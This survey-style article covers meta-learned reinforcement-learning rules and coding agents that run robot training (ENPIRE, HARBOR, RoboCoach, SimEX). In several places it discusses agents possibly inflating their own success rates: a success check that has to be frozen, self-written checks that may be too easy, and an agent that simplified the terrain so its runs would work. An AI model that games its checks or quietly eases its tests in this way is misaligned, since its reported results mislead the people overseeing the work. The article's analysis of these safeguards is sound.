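To work out which command caused a bad result, hand-designed algorithms usually use a value function, which predicts the reward still to come. If the predicted reward drops sharply after command 41, the algorithm attributes most of the bad result to that command. Most algorithms learn the value function by bootstrapping, which means adjusting each prediction towards the reward just received plus the next prediction. Researchers developed these ideas over decades, and a learned rule would have to rediscover them or find something better.

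OpenAI's Evolved Policy Gradients (2018), an early attempt, used an evolution strategy to search for a loss function that a policy could minimize to earn a high reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) went further with Learned Policy Gradient, which learned both what to predict and how to use the predictions. It developed its own alternative to the value function and its own form of bootstrapping. Although the rule was trained entirely in toy environments, it could also train agents to play Atari games at a level the researchers call "non-trivial".

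That was still well short of replacing the standard algorithms. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) criticizes earlier attempts at general learned rules because many failed to outperform hand-designed ones and came with no guarantees. It searches a much smaller space of rules, all of which are proven to improve the policy steadily and reach an optimal one under the conditions of the theory. The search only has to find one component, the drift function, which discourages the new policy from moving too far from the old one. To keep the guarantee, the method excludes any rule that doesn't fit this template.

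#### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a much larger attempt from Google DeepMind, published in *Nature*. Their system has a meta-network, which serves as the reinforcement-learning rule, and a large population of agents that learn by it. Discovery works as follows:

1. Each agent acts in its own environment. Besides choosing actions, it outputs some extra predictions that have no assigned meaning.
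2. The meta-network reads the agent's predictions and rewards and defines a loss for them. The agent changes its policy and its predictions to reduce this loss.
3. The system measures how well the agents perform after these updates and computes a meta-gradient, which shows how to change the meta-network so that the agents would have done better.
4. The changed meta-network goes back to all the agents, and the process repeats.

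The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents' learning rule is meaningless at first. The extra predictions have no preset meaning, so their use can be learned. In the finished rule, some of them predict large rewards or how uncertain the policy is about to become.

Computing the meta-gradient requires differentiating through the agents' own learning, which VeLO's developers avoided by using evolution strategies. This takes a lot of memory. DeepMind made it manageable partly by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the others when needed. It also built software that could run hundreds of agents in parallel.

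The researchers discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then used it, unchanged, to train new agents in ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional virtual worlds. They discovered a later version, Disco103, on the Atari games and both of these sets, a total of 103 environments. The final tests used three games that were not used to discover either version: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

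Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. The rule also worked for agents with far more weights than the agents used to discover it. Adding more environments, and more varied ones, made it stronger. These results are a clear advance on Learned Policy Gradient and make it much more plausible that a machine-discovered rule could come into everyday use.

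DiscoRL, however, is less self-referential than the optimizers of 2021. The meta-network trains the agents, and the meta-gradient updates the meta-network, but nothing learned in the process changes how the meta-gradient works. A stronger rule produces stronger game-playing agents, but they contribute to the next rule only by being used to test the current one. People also chose the meta-network's inputs and outputs, so it could not discover a rule that needed other kinds of information.

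Independent tests are now appearing. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares the Disco rule with three standard algorithms on exploration, using tasks that give a reward only after a series of correct yes-or-no choices. In an idealized version with 8 choices, random guessing succeeds once in 256 attempts, or about 47 times in 12,000. With 16 choices it succeeds once in 65,536, so 12,000 attempts would probably include no successes to learn from. Many robot tasks have this structure, since a gripper that almost closes on a peg gets no reward under a simple success score.

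The field still lacks an agreed way to discover such rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons between the available methods. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) takes another approach, using language models to evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms. People can read an algorithm written as ordinary code, which is hardly possible with the weights of a meta-network.

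### How much of this reaches robots?

VeLO's developers tested it on Ant, a standard simulated four-legged robot with eight motorized joints. With PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, VeLO found a walking gait but earned considerably less reward than Adam at its default settings. With evolution strategies, the policy trained using VeLO learned only to stand still, while the one trained using Adam learned to walk. VeLO's training had included no reinforcement learning, so these results are better evidence about transfer to new kinds of task than about learned optimizers in general.

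Optim4RL and OPEN are attempts to build optimizers for reinforcement learning. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) presents OPEN, which stands for Learned Optimization for Plasticity, Exploration and Non-stationarity. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning late in training, which it can gradually lose. Non-stationarity means that the training data keep changing.

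The changing data are a serious problem for robots. An image classifier trains on the same pictures whatever its optimizer does, but a quadruped's training data come from its own walking. One oversized policy update can make it fall, and the next batch of data then consists mostly of falls, which distort the gradients the optimizer uses for its next update. A learned optimizer that was not trained on such sequences may make the policy even worse.

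Little of this work has involved physical robots. VeLO, the self-trained optimizers and DiscoRL all ran on computer tasks, games or simulations. The learning-rate memory of Meier and colleagues ran on a real robot arm, but it did not train a policy.

Learning a general optimizer on physical robots would take too long. Training takes many updates, and one of VeLO's smaller updates used 10,000 tasks. If each task took 150 seconds of walking, as one adaptation of the Minitaur did, a single robot would need to walk for more than 17 days without a break to complete that update.

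Most walking policies train in simulation, so a learned optimizer or reinforcement-learning rule could be useful without ever running on the robot. But it would have to beat Adam and PPO, which are free, familiar and already fast. If a quadruped trains in an hour, doubling the speed saves half an hour. Faster training wouldn't correct a wrong friction range or a reward that favours dragging a hip along the ground, and a stronger optimizer may even find that kind of gait sooner.

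Training that continues on the real robot would gain more, because every attempt there is expensive. But it starts from a policy that already works, and VeLO handles that case badly. VeLO was trained only on networks that started from random weights. When Metz and colleagues used it to continue training a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. In a simulator, such a jump wastes some computing time, but on a physical quadruped it could cause a fall.

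## What do coding agents change when they run a robot's training?

The editors described so far each change one or two parts of the training process. None of them could fix a bug in the training script, or switch from reinforcement learning to imitation when a task calls for it. A coding agent can do both because the training process A is a set of files, which the agent can edit. In 2026, several groups gave such agents a robot's training code and let them run the experiments.

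### Autoresearch

The method is named after autoresearch, a small public project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. As Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) describe it in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, a coding agent starts with a compact program that trains a language model on a single graphics processor. The agent edits the program, runs a short experiment, reads the result and edits again, with nobody changing the code by hand in between. This is an outer loop like Eureka's, except that the agent can rewrite the body of A as well as its inputs.

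Language-model training suits this loop because a computer can score every run by calculating the model's prediction error. Robot hardware provides no such score. Someone has to judge whether the pin went into the hole, take it out for the next attempt, and stop the arm before it damages itself. Li, Luo and colleagues build their survey around this difference. A software project usually comes with tests, but in the physical world someone has to build a way to judge success, and many of the tests take up robot time.

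### Building the test before the training

*ENPIRE*, which researchers from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley presented in June 2026, deals with this problem by splitting the work into two stages. In the first stage, coding agents build the test with human feedback. They write three things for each task:

1. Safety limits restrict where the arms can go and how they can move. If the robot crosses a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets.
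2. A success check reads the cameras and other sensors and returns 1 or 0.
3. A reset routine puts the objects back so that the next attempt can start without a person.

The check for a zip tie shows how people and agents share this work. People recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the check had to be. The agent then wrote a program that finds the zip tie's strap and head in the images and tests whether the strap passes through the head. The program uses two cameras because, from a single angle, a strap behind the head can appear to be inside it. The agent also got the delay below 150 milliseconds. It could study its errors on the evaluation recordings, but it could not train on them or change how the score was calculated.

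The reset routines return the robot to the hardest part of the task. For pin insertion, the routine picks up a pin and holds it above the hole before the policy takes over. This saves robot time, but the success rate then measures only the insertion, not finding or grasping the pin.

Once people are satisfied with these programs, they freeze them. In the second stage, the agents can call the programs but not edit them. This keeps the agents from inflating their own success rates and is also a safety measure. An agent could still benefit from a mistake in the check, and any mistake would affect every later experiment. Such mistakes are common in more general judges. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a test of 13 failure detectors based on vision-language models. The best had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. ENPIRE's checks are written for one task at a time and tuned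 on recordings of it, so they may well do better.

### Editing the training code

In the second stage, each agent has one robot station, a copy of a basic training codebase, and all the robot data from the current session. Its prompt includes a goal of 100% success over each window of 50 consecutive attempts and an instruction to study different algorithms. The agent can search the internet and run commands without asking for permission.

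The agents can choose among three kinds of method:

- In imitation, or behaviour cloning, a network learns to reproduce recorded actions. The agents also tried adding data from the robot's own attempts and training again.
- In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the success check, using stored attempts, new ones or both.
- With heuristics, the agent writes the policy itself as a program of rules that call tools for vision and motion. The program has no weights to train.

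A coding agent can change a robot's policy directly by writing heuristics, or change how the policy is trained by editing the reinforcement-learning code. *ENPIRE* counts both as autoresearch, so its results include both. The agents used heuristics to solve Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position, and trained networks to solve pin insertion.

The log of one pin-insertion run lists ideas numbered up to at least 76 and shows which of them raised the team's average success rate. A few ideas produced most of the progress. The largest labelled gain, 10.8 percentage points, came from adding an imitation term to reinforcement learning to discourage the policy from straying far from recorded behaviour. Later changes added less, with 1.3 points from compensating for errors in the arm's controller and 0.9 from tuning the batch size. Roboticists already use all of these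 techniques. The agents contributed by finding out which ones worked on this robot and task, work that also takes up much of human engineers' time.

The agents could also combine a trained policy with ordinary code. In a kitchen simulator, an agent improved a vision-language-action model's performance by first using detection and motion planning to move the gripper above the object. The same strategy then worked on a real robot that had to pick up scissors and cut a zip tie.

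### What the 99% means

ENPIRE's headline result is a 99% success rate on real tasks that include Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. The robot succeeds at a task if it completes it within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy with a 44% success rate on a single try would reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ is about 0.99. The tries aren't independent, because the policy sees what went wrong and can adjust, so readers can't calculate the single-try rate from the published figure.

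*ENPIRE* defends the measure by arguing that recovering from mistakes matters for dexterous work. That is reasonable for a pin that the robot can lift and try again, but the measure would be a poor one for a task in which the first failure breaks the part. The target of 50 successes in a row is also less strict than it sounds. A policy with a true success rate of 94% would pass about one such test in 22, and one with a rate of 97% about one in five.

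*ENPIRE* compared three coding agents on simulated and real Push-T. Codex ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Code used Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code used Kimi K2.6. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. In simulation, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. The same simulated push always moves the block the same way, so an agent can tell after a few runs whether an edit helped. On a real table, friction and the robot's movements vary between attempts, so a good edit can look bad by chance. Newer versions of all three models have since come out, so these failures may not apply to today's agents.

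Changing the software around the model can also change the results. On an easier real-world version of Push-T, Codex with GPT-5.5 was the fastest of the three combinations tested, and Codex with Opus 4.7 was the least efficient. In another comparison, an agent that could look at camera images directly succeeded first. An agent with no image understanding came second, ahead of one that had to call a separate tool to describe each image. The tool calls took time, and the other logs evidently contained enough information to solve the task.

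### Eight robots at once

ENPIRE has eight identical stations, each with two arms, its own cameras and a single graphics processor. No central program assigns ideas to the agents. They share their work through Git, which programmers use to track and merge changes to code. Each agent works on its own branch, pushes its changes and results to a common repository, and reads what the others have pushed. When one agent finds a better training recipe, the others can copy a single change or merge its whole branch.

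| Task | One station | Eight stations |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes |

Using eight times as many robots made the work two to three times as fast. For Push-T, total robot time rose from about 5 hours to about 16. The rate of token use, meaning how much text the language models read and write, grew faster than the number of robots. It stayed close to proportional up to four stations, then rose sharply at eight. *ENPIRE* explains that agents in larger teams spend more time summarizing one another's branches, which leaves each robot idle for more of the day.

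A larger fleet is worthwhile if the result is urgent or robots would otherwise sit idle. It gets results faster by running more experiments at once, but the agents in the larger team learned less from each robot-hour than a single agent did.

### Handing over the whole simulated pipeline

ENPIRE's agents start with a working robot and a training codebase. In *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), agents build most of the pipeline in simulation. A user supplies the simulator's code and describes the task, such as stacking three cubes, and what counts as success. Separate agents then install the software, build the simulated scene, write the reward, connect a reinforcement-learning algorithm, set the randomization ranges and tune the algorithm.

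After each stage, HARBOR runs automatic checks called gates. One gate sends random commands to the simulated arm and compares the commanded position with the position the arm reaches. If they differ, the agent gets the error and tries again, and after a fixed number of failures HARBOR asks the user for help. Without such a gate, a fault in the arm's controller might only show up hours later as a policy that fails to learn, and an agent might waste time adjusting the reward.

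The researchers tested this structure on a simple cube-pushing task, with ten repetitions of five stages. With HARBOR, the agents completed 48 of the 50 stages in a total of 44 minutes, at an estimated model cost of $71. Without it, the same model completed 29 stages in 186 minutes and cost $182. Removing only the gates made the work faster, but the number of completed stages fell to 41 and one fault in the video rendering went unnoticed.

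HARBOR's agents also built four manipulation tasks in each of four simulators and trained policies for all of them. Each cell gives the success rate in simulation, followed by the number of successes in ten trials on real robots.

| Task | Isaac Lab | ManiSkill | Genesis | MJLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 89%, 5 | 94%, 6 | 94%, 6 | 22%, 1 |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 94%, 6 | 65%, 4 | 78%, 4 | 12%, 0 |
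| Lift a box with two arms | 100%, 8 | 100%, 8 | 94%, 8 | 100%, 2 |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 97%, 9 | 93%, 7 | 97%, 7 | 0%, 0 |

Policies trained in three of the simulators succeeded on the real robot four to nine times in ten, but those trained in MJLab succeeded at most twice. Li, Jin and colleagues attribute the MJLab failures mainly to physics, because the agents could not find settings that gave stable control of the robot. Agents can also miss this kind of problem when the simulated results look good. In the box task, the MJLab policy was perfect in simulation but lifted the real box only twice.

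For the trials on the real robot, people supplied recordings of it, and HARBOR searched for physics settings that reproduced them, much as SimOpt does. People also gave feedback on the randomization ranges and did the engineering to run the policies on hardware. Systems such as SimEX and Cléo go further, using real failures to correct a simulator.

HARBOR also outperformed Eureka at writing rewards, given the same language model and amount of time. On cube stacking in Isaac Lab, its policies succeeded 89% of the time, while Eureka's never did. HARBOR had an advantage, though, because people had given its agents written advice. This advice led them to build the reward in stages, so that the second cube counted only after the first was in place, while Eureka had to search for such a structure from scratch. HARBOR's agents also reviewed the robot's behaviour after each trial, which helped in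 the drawer task, where they could see the cube hitting the drawer.

HARBOR tuned standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on 12 tasks, and the tuned versions matched or beat the default settings on 11. The defaults weren't tuned for each task, and the tuned versions could use up to twice the training time. Such tuning is useful to an engineer who would otherwise run the defaults, but the comparison doesn't show that the agent tunes better than a person or a conventional search.

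### More than tuning a few numbers

If a coding agent only adjusts numbers such as the learning rate, an ordinary search algorithm could do the same work more cheaply. RoboCoach, the system that Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Digital to Physical*, provides the clearest evidence that agents do more. (The name is ambiguous. *RoboCoach* (2026) is a separate project, in which world models, networks that predict what will happen next, coach a robot's individual skills.)

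In one logged run, RoboCoach's agent was improving a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise. The agent lowered the numerical precision to free memory, then enlarged the model. It made the policy plan further ahead, added variation to the training images and smoothed the actions. It also fixed errors in the code that saved and validated the policy. A conventional search could have tried different model sizes only if someone had listed them as options, and it could not have fixed the code.

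Each round follows the same steps:

1. A coding agent edits a copy of the training code and tests it on ten simulated attempts to catch crashes.
2. The full training run starts, and the agent can consult its error messages and learning curves.
3. A vision-language model watches videos of the trained policy and describes what went wrong, for example that the arm jerks and knocks the object aside.
4. A second agent reads all of this and decides whether the next edit should build on the latest version, return to the best one so far, or start again from the original code.

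The last step prevents the agent from spending all its rounds on a version that trains smoothly but grasps badly. On four simulated tasks, the full system averaged 61% success. The average was 52% without the ability to go back, 50% without error messages and other text output, 56% without the videos, and 57% without the learning curves.

Across 32 simulated tasks and seven language models, RoboCoach averaged 73%, compared with 60% for the simulators' reference code and 39% for code that a model wrote once, without feedback. The gap between 39% and 73% is good evidence that the feedback loop helps. The lead over the reference code is harder to interpret because some of the references were weak. The reference policy for standing a peg upright succeeded 12% of the time and the one for inserting a peg from the side never did, while the best code written without feedback reached 100% and 94%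 on those tasks. Lei and colleagues caution that the references are not an upper bound on what people can do.

The tests on real robots used references that people had prepared with the same computing budget:

| Task | Human-designed configuration | RoboCoach |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Stack cubes | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Put a container on a plate | 11 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
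| Hit a block with a hammer | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The average success rate over the four tasks rose from 0.51 to 0.68, and the robots succeeded ten more times in 56 attempts overall. RoboCoach was ahead on every task, so a real advantage is plausible, but the banana result depends on a single attempt. Between training runs, the agent received videos of the real robot's attempts and proposed a new configuration. DrEureka lacked this outer loop with real feedback.

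### People choose the direction

The quadruped study by Khandelwal and Gupta was entirely in simulation, but it gives the most detailed account of what an agent does from day to day. Claude, working through a coding environment called OpenCode, ran experiments with a 12-joint quadruped on rough terrain in fourteen waves, each based on the results of the previous one. People gave it short, broad instructions, such as to tune two types of policy or consult a public reference implementation. Claude chose the individual edits, started the runs on four graphics processors and stopped the ones that failed.

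In the first five waves, most runs on rough terrain froze partway through. The agent tested several explanations. Simulating fewer robots at once delayed the freezes but didn't prevent them, which suggested that the load on the computer was not the main cause. In the sixth wave, the agent changed the terrain and found that the freezes occurred on terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes. After it replaced these with slopes and uneven ground, long runs became possible, although some later runs still froze.

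This was competent troubleshooting, and the later comparisons of rewards would have meant little without it. But it left the final policy training on ground without boxes or stairs, so we can't infer much from its results about how well it would climb them. An agent allowed to edit the terrain can get an experiment to work by making the terrain simpler, so someone has to check whether the change matters.

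The agent next copied four reward terms from the reference code, including one for moving diagonal pairs of legs together. Its first penalties were too strong, and the robot fell in every episode. The robot walked when the penalties were milder. Over the next waves, the agent varied one weight at a time and combined the best values. The measure of progress was velocity error, the difference between the commanded and actual speed. The best error fell from 0.38 in the third wave to 0.263 in the twelfth, and the last two waves brought no improvement.

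Two of the late experiments show why the reward could not serve as the measure J:

| Experiment | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 63, the best policy | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 66, with more weight on following the command | 174.1 | 0.282 |

In experiment 66, the robot earned more reward because the agent had increased the points for the same behaviour, but the robot followed commands slightly less well. An agent that judged its edits by total reward would have kept the worse policy.

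Khandelwal and Gupta did not compare the agent with a person doing the same work, and they describe the result as autonomous execution within directions that people set. Some of the important ideas came from outside the agent. People suggested looking at reference code for the terrain settings, and the agent copied reward terms that other roboticists had designed.

### What carries over to the next task

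An engineer's experience on one robot project usually makes the next one easier. But a coding agent starts each session with the same weights, so it can carry experience over only through files it can read in the next session.

*ENPIRE* normally deletes the data, logs and trained policies from earlier sessions so that each agent starts fresh. In one test, it kept a summary that the agents wrote after the pin-insertion project, describing how their training recipes had developed. The researchers added this summary to the instructions for a new task, inserting a graphics card into a motherboard, and deleted everything else. *ENPIRE* describes the resulting success rate as high. Measuring how much the summary contributed would require a second run on the same task without it.

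After each round of tuning, HARBOR's main agent writes short notes on which reward terms helped and which settings were unstable, labelled by simulator, task and algorithm. With these notes, HARBOR designed the cube-stacking reward a second time in 30 minutes, compared with 4 hours the first time. But the notes came from the same task, so the agent could have saved time by reusing its earlier answer. The graphics-card test is more relevant to learning across tasks, though the card and pin tasks still have a lot in common.

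| System | What the agent could edit | What it could not edit | What survived to the next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ENPIRE* | Training code, choice of method, heuristic programs | Safety limits, resets and success checks, once frozen | A written summary, in one test |
| HARBOR | Simulated task, reward, randomization ranges, training scripts, algorithm settings | The user's task description and success condition | Short notes in a shared memory |
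| RoboCoach | Policy design, data handling, training and validation code | The final success measure, computing budget and restricted files | Nothing; its memory covers one task, and transfer between tasks is future work |
| Quadruped study | Reward, terrain, training settings, simulator start-up code | The broad topic of each phase, which people chose | Not tested; records passed between waves of a single task |

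In HARBOR, the user states what counts as success, but an agent turns that statement into code, so the simulated success rates in its row depend on a check that an agent wrote. Agents also write ENPIRE's success checks, but people approve them before any training starts.

None of these systems changed the language model's weights, but the text the model is given can make a large difference. In HARBOR's cube-pushing test, the reward-writing stage succeeded in nine runs out of ten with the written material and two out of ten without it. That material included templates, reference documents and human advice as well as notes from earlier runs, and the researchers removed all of it together. The result shows that the agent depends heavily on good instructions, but not how many of them it could have written itself.

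## Can an agent correct the simulator from failures on the real robot?

One of HARBOR's policies lifted a box perfectly in simulation but usually failed on the real robot. A search for high scores in a simulator tends to find policies that rely on the simulator's errors. If simulated rubber grips slightly too well, a grasp that depends on the extra grip scores highly, and only a trial on the real robot reveals the mistake.

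*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the problem can be. Coding agents designed small robots from plastic building parts, along with motor programs to drive them over obstacles. The first version of the simulator used public data about the parts. The researchers built 15 robots that had passed in this simulator, but all 44 attempts on real courses failed. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh.

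Failures on the real robot contain information about the simulator as well as the robot. SimOpt and BayesSim use recordings from real robots to adjust numerical simulator settings that people have listed. A coding agent can also rewrite the simulator's code to add an effect that was missing.

### A rough simulator and a toolbox

In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a two-armed robot. A coding agent first builds an approximate simulation from a photograph of the workspace, a description of the objects in it, an empty model of the robot's station and a library of 3D shapes.

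The agent then improves a "toolbox" of two files. One contains code for perception and movement, and the other explains how to use that code, including its measured limits and known failures. For each attempt, a language model reads both files and writes a new control program. SimEX discards this program afterwards and carries over only the toolbox.

SimEX improves code without changing any neural weights. The agent can edit the toolbox and the simulator, but not the robot's low-level interface, which provides camera images, joint positions and basic motion commands.

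The first stage runs entirely in simulation, on tasks the agent sets itself. In each iteration, the agent tries 24 to 32 variations, writes a success check for each, and looks for a pattern in the failures. It picks one weakness, builds about ten training tasks around it, and edits the toolbox until the results improve. It must also test each candidate edit on four to six tasks the toolbox could already solve, to guard against losing old abilities. Four copies of this process run in parallel for 20 iterations each and can share ideas but not code.

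An agent that writes its own checks could make them too easy. That would waste iterations, but it could not directly inflate the final results, because the researchers wrote the evaluation tasks and kept them from the agent.

### From a failed trial to a repair

In the second stage, the robot gets five real trials per task. After each trial, SimEX goes through the following cycle:

1. It replays the same control program in the simulator.
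2. The agent compares the real and simulated recordings. If the simulation does not reproduce the behaviour that mattered, the agent edits the simulator and replays the program until it does.
3. The agent writes down several explanations of what the toolbox lacks and builds repairs based on them, normally four.
4. SimEX runs each repaired toolbox and the current one on the failed trial and on five new test scenes.
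5. The agent studies the videos and scores, then picks a repair for the next real trial or keeps the current toolbox.

The agent picks the winner without using a formula, and it can ignore a good score if it thinks the simulator is unreliable for that test. The simulator edits remain in place for later trials.

*RoboBuilder* uses a similar cycle. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels that crossed a row of round bumps in simulation, but on the real course the wheels spun against a ridge. After watching the video, the agent lowered the simulated friction between the plastic and the bumps, and the simulated robot got stuck in the same way. The agent then redesigned the robot with whegs (rotating legs used in place of wheels) driven through worm gears. The rebuilt robot crossed the real bumps.

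Reproducing a failure does not prove that the agent has found its cause, or the right number. Take an invented example in which a gripper holds a 0.5-kilogram box between two fingers. The box stays up if

2 × friction × grip force ≥ weight

The box weighs 4.9 newtons and each finger presses with 5 newtons. With a simulated friction coefficient of 0.6, the fingers can hold 6 newtons, so the simulated lift succeeds. The real coefficient is 0.4, so they can hold only 4 newtons and the real box slips.

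Suppose the agent lowers the simulated friction to 0.45, and the box now slips in simulation too. If the agent then raises the grip to 6 newtons, the repair passes in simulation, where the fingers can hold 5.4 newtons, but fails on the robot, where they can hold only 4.8. Making the simulated box heavier would also have reproduced the slip, so the slip alone doesn't show which setting is wrong. SimOpt's peg task has the same kind of ambiguity.

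*RoboBuilder* has a safeguard against this. The agent can give a range for any quantity it cannot determine exactly, and a redesign must pass at least three of five simulations with values drawn from those ranges and small changes to the motors. If friction varied between 0.3 and 0.45 in the example, a 6-newton grip would hold in only about 28% of draws, while an 8-newton grip would hold in about 96%. This test would usually reject the 6-newton grip and accept the 8-newton grip, which also works on the real box.

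Nehme and colleagues also limit how much an agent can change. For each failure, the agent may adjust two existing parameters, add one new parameter and write up to 150 lines of code. They accept the change only if the robot now fails in simulation the same way it did on video. SimEX leaves this comparison to the agent's judgement.

### Ten minutes on the robot

Hu and colleagues tested SimEX on three tasks with a real robot: putting four plates in a tote, folding a towel in half, and showing the barcodes of two objects to a scanner before stowing them. Each method that learned from real trials got five per task, which took about 10 minutes of robot time. They then tested every method ten times on each task.

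| Method | Plates | Towel | Barcodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program written from the starting toolbox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Practice in simulation only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Skill notes from simulation, then real trials (based on a system called ASPIRE) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Repair from real trials only (based on *ENPIRE*) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 30 |
| SimEX | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 of 30 |

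The gap is far too large to be explained by luck in the test attempts. But Hu and colleagues wrote the *ENPIRE* version in the table themselves and limited it to five trials and to editing control code. The original system trained networks and used hours of robot time. The table shows that SimEX makes much better use of a few trials, but it is little evidence of which system would do better with a full day on the robot.

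The 10 minutes also exclude computing time. On the barcode tasks, the agent spent an average of 5.4 hours thinking in each of the four first-stage copies and another 31 minutes in the second stage. A person reset the scene between real trials, and all the tests used one type of robot.

### What the simulator adds between trials

Repeating the whole adaptation many times on hardware would take too long, so Hu and colleagues replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had different physics code. The agent could not inspect this simulator. Each percentage below is an average over the seven tasks in a group, with 25 attempts per task.

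| Version | Plates | Towels | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SimEX | 94% | 67% | 85% |
| Repairs made without the simulator | 79% | 39% | 58% |
| First stage aimed at a fixed target, without self-set tasks | 60% | 47% | 24% |
| Practice in simulation only | 27% | 36% | 1% |

Broad practice before the first trial mattered most for plates and barcodes. For towels, removing the simulator between trials hurt performance more than removing that early practice, even though Hu and colleagues describe their towel simulator as coarse.

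It is harder to say how much the simulator edits contributed, because none of the ablations keeps the screening while leaving the simulator uncorrected, which would test this directly. The version in the second row lacks replay, written hypotheses and screening, so it differs from full SimEX in several ways.

The narrower ablations all used the barcode tasks. Success fell from 85% to 78% when the agent could build only one repair per trial. That drop came entirely from one task, a prism lying against a wall, where successes fell from 19 of 25 to 5, while the other six tasks together barely changed. Success fell from 85% to 72% when the agent did not write hypotheses first. In the first stage, using one copy instead of four reduced success to 66%, and leaving out the old tasks reduced it to 69%.

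Some of the benefit of diagnosis may also come from advice that would help with any failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) examines 252 failed robot programs. Giving the agent a fixed instruction for each type of failure, such as to grasp an object before lifting it, led to success within five retries in 85.3% of cases, compared with 68.3% for generating new programs without advice. Instructions meant for a different type of failure worked about as well. The failures in that study were simpler than a badly angled grasp beside a wall, but it would still be useful to compare SimEX with a version that gives fixed advice.

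The choice of coding agent made a difference too. On the barcode tasks, Hu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with three other models, both for improving the toolbox and for writing the control programs:

| Model | Full SimEX | Repairs made without the simulator | Best outside method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 85% | 58% | 18% |
| Opus 5 | 77% | 62% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 55% | 11% |
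| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 55% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did equally well without the simulator, but Astra did 15 points better with it. A stronger model may therefore be better at designing simulated experiments or at judging which results to trust. This interpretation is tentative because each task had only five adaptation runs.

Hu and colleagues also let the coding agent control the robot directly, choosing each movement after seeing the result of the last one. It completed none of 15 attempts in the time allowed. It spent about 40 minutes per attempt waiting for the model's replies, whereas writing a whole program in advance took about 30 seconds.

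### When the simulator trains a neural policy

SimEX uses the simulator to test code. Other systems train a policy's weights in a simulator, so the policy depends more on the simulator's accuracy.

DexSim2Real tunes its simulator before training, using about 200 to 300 realism queries per task to GPT-4V, a vision-language model. Zeng and colleagues report that the trained policies' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower on the real robot than in simulation, compared with 28.5 points lower with ordinary domain randomization.

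The improvement cannot be attributed to the ratings alone, because the full system also had touch sensing and a training curriculum that the ordinary version lacked. More importantly for correcting a simulator, GPT-4V receives no information about failed attempts. If the real peg keeps jamming in its hole, the photographs of the scene stay the same, and so does the rating.

A replay can detect that kind of error. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular workstation. The agent adjusts the objects' positions and contact settings until a replayed robot recording matches the real camera views. It then practises tasks in the twin and works out how to recover from failures, for example by setting a fallen cup upright. The successful attempts become training data for two neural policies, one for the task and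 one for recovery.

Even with a fitted twin, the robots needed a lot of real experience. Average success on four real tasks rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after the policies trained on data collected as the robots worked, including human demonstrations. Adding recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On one task, the share of attempts that needed human help fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds of data collection.

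Cléo (December 2026) also combines these steps. According to its developers, it builds a simulation, generates data in it and trains a policy on that data.

### How accurate does the simulator need to be?

Hu and colleagues argue that a roughly correct simulator is enough, because SimEX transfers knowledge and procedures instead of a trained policy. The simulator has to get general behaviour right, such as that pinching a plate by its rim works better than grasping it from above. The exact success rates matter less. If two repairs would succeed on the real robot 60% and 30% of the time, a simulator in which they succeed 90% and 50% of the time greatly overestimates both but still ranks them correctly.

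*SO-101 Bench* (2026) offers some support. It compares one policy trained and tested on a real robot arm with another trained and tested in the arm's digital twin. With familiar objects, 69% of the real failures and 62% of the simulated ones were placement errors. With unfamiliar types of object, most failures in both settings came from poor grasps or from misunderstanding the scene or instruction. Failures in the twin were therefore a reasonable guide to failures on the real arm, though success rates were lower in the twin. The two policies were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap in success rates came from the simulator.

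Simulators can also rank policies usefully without matching their exact success rates. *Physical AI* describes a method that runs a few trials both in simulation and on the robot, estimates the simulator's bias from the pairs, and uses that estimate to correct a much larger set of simulated results. The correction needs rechecking whenever the policy or the conditions change, which is a problem for any system like SimEX because each repair changes the program. A simulator that reproduces a failed grasp from above may be wrong about a sideways grasp, which touches the plate in different places.

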